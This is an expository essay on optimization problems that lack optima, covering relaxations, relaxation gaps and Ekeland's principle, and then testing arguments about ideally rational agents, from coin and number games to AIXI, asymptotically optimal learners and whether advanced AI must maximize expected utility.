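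Young's *generalized curves* have a height y(x) at each point, as ordinary functions do, but replace the single slope with a probability distribution over slopes whose mean is y′(x). The integrand at each point is the average of f over this distribution. In the sawtooth problem, we can take y = 0 with slopes +1 and −1 in equal proportions. The mean slope is 0, as required, and the integrand is 0² plus the average of two zeros, so this generalized curve attains the infimum. It also shows how to build ordinary functions that come close to the infimum, by staying near zero and switching rapidly between the two slopes for equal lengths.

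Slope distributions don't help with the jump in the y² + |y′| example, because a limit would need an infinite slope. For such problems, *A space-time relaxation for L^1 optimal control problems* (Kampschulte, 2020) treats the path as a curve in space and time together, so a jump becomes a vertical segment. In this example, the relaxed solution runs along zero to x = 1 and then climbs vertically to 1, giving a value of exactly 1.

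A relaxation is useful for the original problem only if the two infima agree. They do in the sawtooth problem, but additional constraints can create a *relaxation gap*. Korda and Ríos-Zertuche (2022) give a simple case in *The gap between a variational problem and its occupation measure relaxation*. The objective is the distance from y′ to the nearer of +1 and −1, and y must be zero everywhere. The only allowed function is y = 0, which has value 1. The relaxed problem still allows the equal mixture of slopes +1 and −1, which has value 0. The original problem can't approach this value with sawtooth functions, because even the finest sawtooth takes nonzero values.

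Gaps also occur under much milder constraints. *Young measure relaxation gaps for controllable systems with smooth state constraints* (Augier, Korda and Ríos-Zertuche, 2025) constructs a smooth control problem whose paths must stay inside a closed ball in four or more dimensions. Any two points of the ball can be joined by an allowed path, yet the relaxed infimum is strictly lower than the original one. The gap disappears if the ball constraint is removed. The construction starts from a region that spirals around a straight path. An ordinary path that approximates the relaxed solution has to follow the spiral, and the turns raise its objective value by at least a fixed amount, however close it stays to the straight path.

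The same authors give two conditions that each rule out a gap in *Sufficient conditions for the absence of relaxation gaps in state-constrained optimal control* (2025). The first is that the relaxed infimum stays the same when we exclude the boundary of the region. The second is, roughly, that the system can move inwards at every boundary point, so a zigzag has room to stay inside. If neither condition holds, we can solve the relaxed problem again on a slightly smaller region, and the gap is at most the difference between the two relaxed infima. These results require some regularity of the system, and the second also restricts the conditions at the end point.

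### Near-optimal solutions

Often we don't need an optimum. The ten-tooth sawtooth has an objective value of 0.0008, and no function has a value below 0, so the sawtooth is within 0.0008 of the best possible value. That is enough for most purposes, and we can show it with just a function and a lower bound, without assuming that an optimum exists.

Ekeland's variational principle adds a guarantee about necessary conditions. It applies to a function F that is bounded below on a complete space, which is one where every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. The value of F at a limit must also never exceed the limit of its values. Let u be a point where F is within ε of its infimum, and choose any distance λ > 0. As doc.surf's *Ekeland's variational principle* states the result, there is then a point v such that

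- F(v) ≤ F(u),
- v is within distance λ of u, and
- F(w) + (ε/λ) · d(v, w) > F(v) for every other point w, where d is distance.

So v is at least as good as u and is the exact, unique minimum of a slightly altered problem. If F is differentiable, its derivative at v has size at most ε/λ. For example, with ε = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, v lies within 0.01 of u and the derivative at v has size at most 0.01.

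The proof repeatedly moves to a new point, and each move must lower F by at least ε/λ times the distance moved. Since F can fall by at most ε in total, the moves cover a distance of at most λ. If we choose each move to be nearly as good as any available, the points converge to one from which no further move gives the required decrease.

*Nonconvex minimization problems* (Ekeland, 1979) applies Ekeland's principle to optimization and control, among other fields. The principle gives near-optimal points that nearly satisfy the necessary conditions, but a point that satisfies those conditions need not be near-optimal. In the sawtooth problem, y = 0 satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation exactly, yet its value is 1 above the infimum. Ekeland's principle cannot produce y = 0 from a near-optimal sawtooth, because the point it gives never has a higher value than the starting point.

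### Reporting failure

A procedure for solving optimization problems should also detect when there is no optimum. Linear programming is a good model. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints. It may have an optimum, it may have no solution that satisfies the constraints, or its solutions may improve without limit. Maximizing x + y, where x and y are at least 0, can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the other constraints.

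| Further constraints | Outcome | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2y ≤ 4 and 2x + y ≤ 5 | Solved: the maximum is 3, at x = 2, y = 1 | Adding the constraints gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y ≤ 3 |
| x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1 | Infeasible: no point is allowed | The first two constraints give x + y ≥ 2 |
| None | Unbounded | The point x = y = t is allowed for every t ≥ 0 |

A solver must report which outcome it has found and, ideally, a proof. The proof in the first row is a direct comparison with every allowed point. If a linear program has a finite supremum, some allowed point attains it, provided that the constraints include their boundaries (≤ and not <).

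Nonlinear problems do have this fourth outcome, and software can easily miss it. A method that stops wherever the derivative is zero would stop immediately if we started it at y = 0 in the sawtooth problem, and might report a solution with objective value 1. Dividing the interval into m equal pieces and using one slope on each also hides the lack of a minimum. Steep functions have large objective values, so we can ignore them, and the compactness theorem then guarantees a best function for each m. For even m, its objective value is at most 1/(3m²), the value for a sawtooth with m/2 teeth. A single run would therefore find a true minimum of the simplified problem. We can see the warning sign by increasing m, because the minimum value keeps falling towards 0 and the slopes never settle down.

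## How to test an argument about an ideally rational agent

Arguments about ideally rational agents often have this form: any agent without property P could do better, so the ideal agent has P. This is an improvement step applied to agents or plans. At most, it proves that an ideal agent would have P if there were one.

Before accepting more than that, we need to check that "better" has a definite meaning for all the plans under comparison and that one of the plans is at least as good as every other.

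### A coin game

*The Number Choosing Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a good example. You start with 100 units of utility, a numerical measure of how much you value an outcome. You can flip a fair coin as often as you like. Each head triples your utility, and a tail reduces it to zero.

| Planned flips | Chance of no tails | Utility if no tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
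| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 300 | 150 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 900 | 225 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 5,904,900 | about 5,767 |
| Never stop | 0 | – | 0 |

Planning n flips has an expected utility of 100 × 1.5ⁿ, so a player who plans to stop could always do better by planning one more flip. Never stopping is therefore the only candidate for the ideal plan, and it seems to follow that the ideal player never stops. As in Perron's argument, the only candidate is the worst one, because a player who never stops will eventually flip a tail with probability 1.

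A different improvement step leads to a different plan. Suppose the step replaces "never stop" with a single flip and doubles the number of flips in every other plan that has at least one. Each change raises the expected utility, and the only plan left unchanged is to make no flips. An ideal player would therefore have to flip forever and also never flip, so no ideal player exists.

### Naming a number and drinking a wine

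In the post's main game, you name any finite number and receive that much utility. There is no penalty for naming a long number. Naming x + 1 is always better than naming x, so there is no best choice. Perron's argument applies exactly to this game, and implies that the ideal player would name 1.

In a variant of the game, the player must name a number below 100. Utility is now bounded, but there is still no best choice, since 99.9 is better than 99, 99.99 is better still, and so on. Unlike the main game, where utility has no upper bound, this variant has near-optimal choices. For example, 99.99 is within 0.01 of the supremum.

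The philosopher John Pollock published a similar puzzle in the journal *Noûs* in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. EverBetter Wine improves forever, and the question is when to drink it. An immortal drinker would always do better to wait another day, but never drinking the wine is no good either. A drinker who knew the date of their death would have only finitely many days left, so there would be a best day to drink it, the last one.

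Some problems look like this but do have an optimum. In *An optimal stopping paradox*, a company's value grows steadily while it faces a constant risk of collapse. Suppose it gains £1 million in value each year and survives for t years with probability e^(−t/10). According to the post, the owner faces the same problem at every moment, so an owner who waits once will wait forever and receive nothing.

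But the owner has more to lose as the company grows. Waiting another year gains about £1 million if the company survives, while the expected loss from its failing is about £0.5 million in year 5 and about £2 million in year 20. Selling in year t has an expected value of t · e^(−t/10) million pounds, which peaks at about £3.7 million when t = 10. So we can't assume either that a best choice exists or that none does.

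### Is nobody perfectly rational?

The number game argument defines perfect rationality as the ability to maximize utility, and correctly concludes that no agent in the game is perfectly rational under that definition. A follow-up paper, *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, says that anyone who assumes a perfectly rational agent must prove that one exists for the relevant class of problems. To prove this, it is enough to show that the agent has a finite number of options, each with a finite utility.

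Some commenters rejected the definition. One said it begs the question, since nobody can maximize utility where there is no maximum. Another compared the game to an unbounded linear program, where the right response is to report that there is no solution. The author replied that the player still has to name a number. That's true, but failing to find a maximum that doesn't exist isn't a failure of reasoning. We can still call one choice more rational than another, even if none is perfect. Since the two sides agree about the game, their dispute is mainly over the meaning of "rational".

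Others called the game unrealistic because naming a huge number takes time and the player would eventually die. The author grants that such limits give real players a best choice, and claims only that logic alone does not guarantee one. An argument about real agents should mention these limits, since they are the reason a best choice exists. Another objection was to unbounded utility, but the version of the game with numbers below 100 avoids it.

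The reply that a player should pick a good enough number is more useful in some games than in others. The author argues that the main game has no objective threshold for "good enough". If any stopping point counts as perfectly rational, then so does naming 1, even for a player who starts a million units in debt and could have cleared the debt by naming a larger number, with no loss. This is a good argument against calling an arbitrary choice perfect, but it doesn't show that a player with a definite goal, such as clearing the debt, would be wrong to name a number that achieves it. In the version with numbers below 100, players can also state how far their number is from the supremum, 100.

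One commenter concluded that it is rational to keep speaking forever, since at any time the player can expect to gain more by continuing. But the player receives nothing until they stop. Another commenter compared this to a trader who wants wine but can buy it only by giving up a licence to trade wheat. With the licence, the trader can earn the price of any amount of wine, so they never give it up and never get any wine.

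### When an optimal policy exists

In formal theories of agents, a *policy* is a rule that specifies an agent's action in every situation. An agent that acts forever has infinitely many policies, even if it has only two actions, so the claim that an optimal policy exists needs a proof.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives sufficient conditions. The agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, rewards are bounded, and the weights on future rewards have a finite sum. The compactness theorem used for polygons explains why this is enough:

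- **The value of a policy is continuous.** Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If two policies agree for the first ten steps, their values differ by at most 1/1,024, because that is the total weight of all later rewards.
- **The set of policies is compact.** Take any infinite sequence of policies and list the situations that the agent may meet. Infinitely many of the policies choose the same action in the first situation. Infinitely many of those also agree in the second, and so on. Following these choices down the list gives a policy to which a subsequence converges.

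*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses compactness and continuity in the same way to show that an optimal policy always exists for agents that are unsure how their environment works and judge each policy by its worst case.

These conditions cover AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting. Other agents may do better in particular environments.

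Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. They warn that some of these functions have no optimal policy. In their example, an agent can wait or act at each step, and it receives 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t. The payoff is not discounted, so acting one step later is always better. An agent that chose each action by the supremum of what it could still achieve would wait forever and receive 0.

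Wyeth and Hutter therefore require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that histories sharing a long enough beginning have nearly the same utility. The example fails this condition because, however long the agent has waited, it may still end up with almost 1 or with 0. They show that a continuous utility function guarantees an optimal policy. Discounting also repairs the example. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, acting at step 2 is worth 1/8, more than acting at any other step.

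Even without continuity or discounting, the agent can commit in advance to a near-optimal policy. Acting at step 100 gives 0.99, within 0.01 of the supremum. The commitment matters because an agent that reconsidered at step 100 would find it better to wait one more step.

### When "better" has no meaning

In the games above, we can at least compare any two finite plans. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) describes a more basic failure. Suppose an agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower bound on each probability, and its utility depends on what it perceives. If we can also compute perceptions that guarantee utility above any given level, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

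The proof finds environments whose utilities grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. Suppose, for example, that environment n has probability 1/2ⁿ and utility 2ⁿ. Each environment then contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. To show this for any probabilities of the kind described, de Blanc uses a function that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Some simple environments produce utilities that grow like this function, so infinitely many of these environments contribute at least 1 to the sum.

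An argument that some policy "could do better" in expected utility fails here, because expected utility doesn't rank the policies. A bounded utility function avoids this problem. So does a continuous one if there are finitely many actions and perceptions, because a continuous function on a compact set is bounded. De Blanc says the paper's most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions, since people care about their families and not just about their perceptions of them.

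Another option is to change how we compare prospects. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the value of the future for which standard expected value theory never ranks one option above another. Wilkinson shows that a strong enough extension of the theory can evaluate this distribution. Someone who uses such an extension still has to show that a best option exists.

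### The ideal learner

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn about it, so we can't expect it to act optimally from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider a weaker ideal. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a given class, the gap between its value and the best possible value converges to zero.

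They prove that no policy achieves this for all deterministic computable environments if the weights on future rewards are computable. Each environment has an optimal policy of its own, but no single policy learns to do as well in all of them. The proof is easy to follow if each reward has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and we scale values so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1:

1. Suppose that a strongly asymptotically optimal policy exists. Put it in an environment where the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0.
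2. Playing "down" three times in a row sacrifices about 27% of the value available. The policy can't keep doing this, so after some time T it never plays "down" three times in a row.
3. Now build a second environment that is identical until T. After that, three "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1, which the agent receives for the third "down" and for every later one.
4. The policy never finds this reward, because everything it sees is the same as in the first environment. Its value stays at 1/2 or less, while always playing "down" is worth 0.81. The gap never closes, which contradicts the assumption.

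Like the argument with N + 1, this proof refutes the assumption that an ideal exists. From the first environment alone, we might have concluded that the ideal learner eventually stops exploring, and from the second, that it must keep exploring. These conclusions conflict, as do the conclusions that the largest integer is 1 and that it is 7, so no policy of this kind is ideal.

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem depends on the class of environments and on the kind of policy. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) constructs asymptotically optimal agents for any finite or compact class of environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives an agent that succeeds in all computable environments if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only policies that fix one action for each situation,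 and this agent explores at random. The agent is not computable, and no computable policy can achieve the same result.

A weaker requirement is that the *average* gap shrink to zero. Lattimore and Hutter show that, with weights like those above, some policy meets this requirement, but no computable policy does. With other weights, no policy meets it. Kim (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proves that an agent that learns the values of actions directly, without a model of its environment, eventually comes within any chosen distance of optimal. The proof assumes, roughly, that the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the truth.

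Even strong asymptotic optimality doesn't guarantee that an agent does well. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent meets this standard if it gets itself into a terrible state it can't escape, because from then on no policy could do better.

### Must an ideal agent maximize expected utility?

A well-known argument about advanced AI also relies on improvement. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets it out in detail. It starts from a theorem that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

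- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative outcome is the same in both cases.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other such gamble. (This is a condition on preferences, unlike the continuity of a utility function.)

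The next step is the claim that an agent violating any of these axioms will accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has the same fruit and three fewer pennies. The conclusion is that a sufficiently capable AI, since it would avoid such losses, would act as if it maximized expected utility.

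The guaranteed loss shows that the agent could do better, but not that an expected utility maximizer would avoid such a loss. For a finite series of trades, we can prove that it would. A maximizer accepts a trade only if its expected utility doesn't fall, so the whole series can't guarantee it a loss.

The proof fails when there are infinitely many trades. In the coin game, each flip raises expected utility by half, so a maximizer that decides one flip at a time accepts every flip and, with probability 1, loses everything. Bales avoids such cases by considering only finite sequences of decisions. But even a single decision may have no best option, as in the number game. Every choice in that game is worse than some other, whatever the agent's preferences, so rationality can't require avoiding all such choices.

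Bales mainly objects that nobody has given an argument of this kind for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. This agent would pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of C. The payment isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may seem foolish, because it buys a reduction in risk. So the improvement step doesn't eliminate every agent that fails to maximize expected utility.

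Elliott Thornley has raised a separate objection, about completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a piano and a holiday, even when €10 is added to the holiday. It might swap the holiday plus €10 for the piano, and then swap the piano for the holiday alone, losing €10. Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would keep the piano. This policy protects it from such losses without requiring it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

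Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing strategies that are worse by their own standards. The theorems people cite either do not concern such strategies, constrain only beliefs, or assume completeness. The objection is that agents can avoid these strategies without maximizing expected utility. Unlike Perron's paradox, it does not depend on whether an optimum exists.

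One reply is to assume completeness, since a theorem still shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids such strategies must act as if it maximizes expected utility. Thornley accepts this, but it leaves open whether advanced AI will have complete preferences. Some critics find completeness a reasonable assumption. Others point out that comparing every pair of options takes a lot of computation, so a capable agent might do better to leave some options uncompared. Bales suspects that the argument from exploitation does support completeness if the aim is only to model an AI's behavior, but doesn't defend this view in detail. Thornley's policy lets an agent avoid losses without having complete preferences, so anyone who expects advanced AI to have them needs a further reason.
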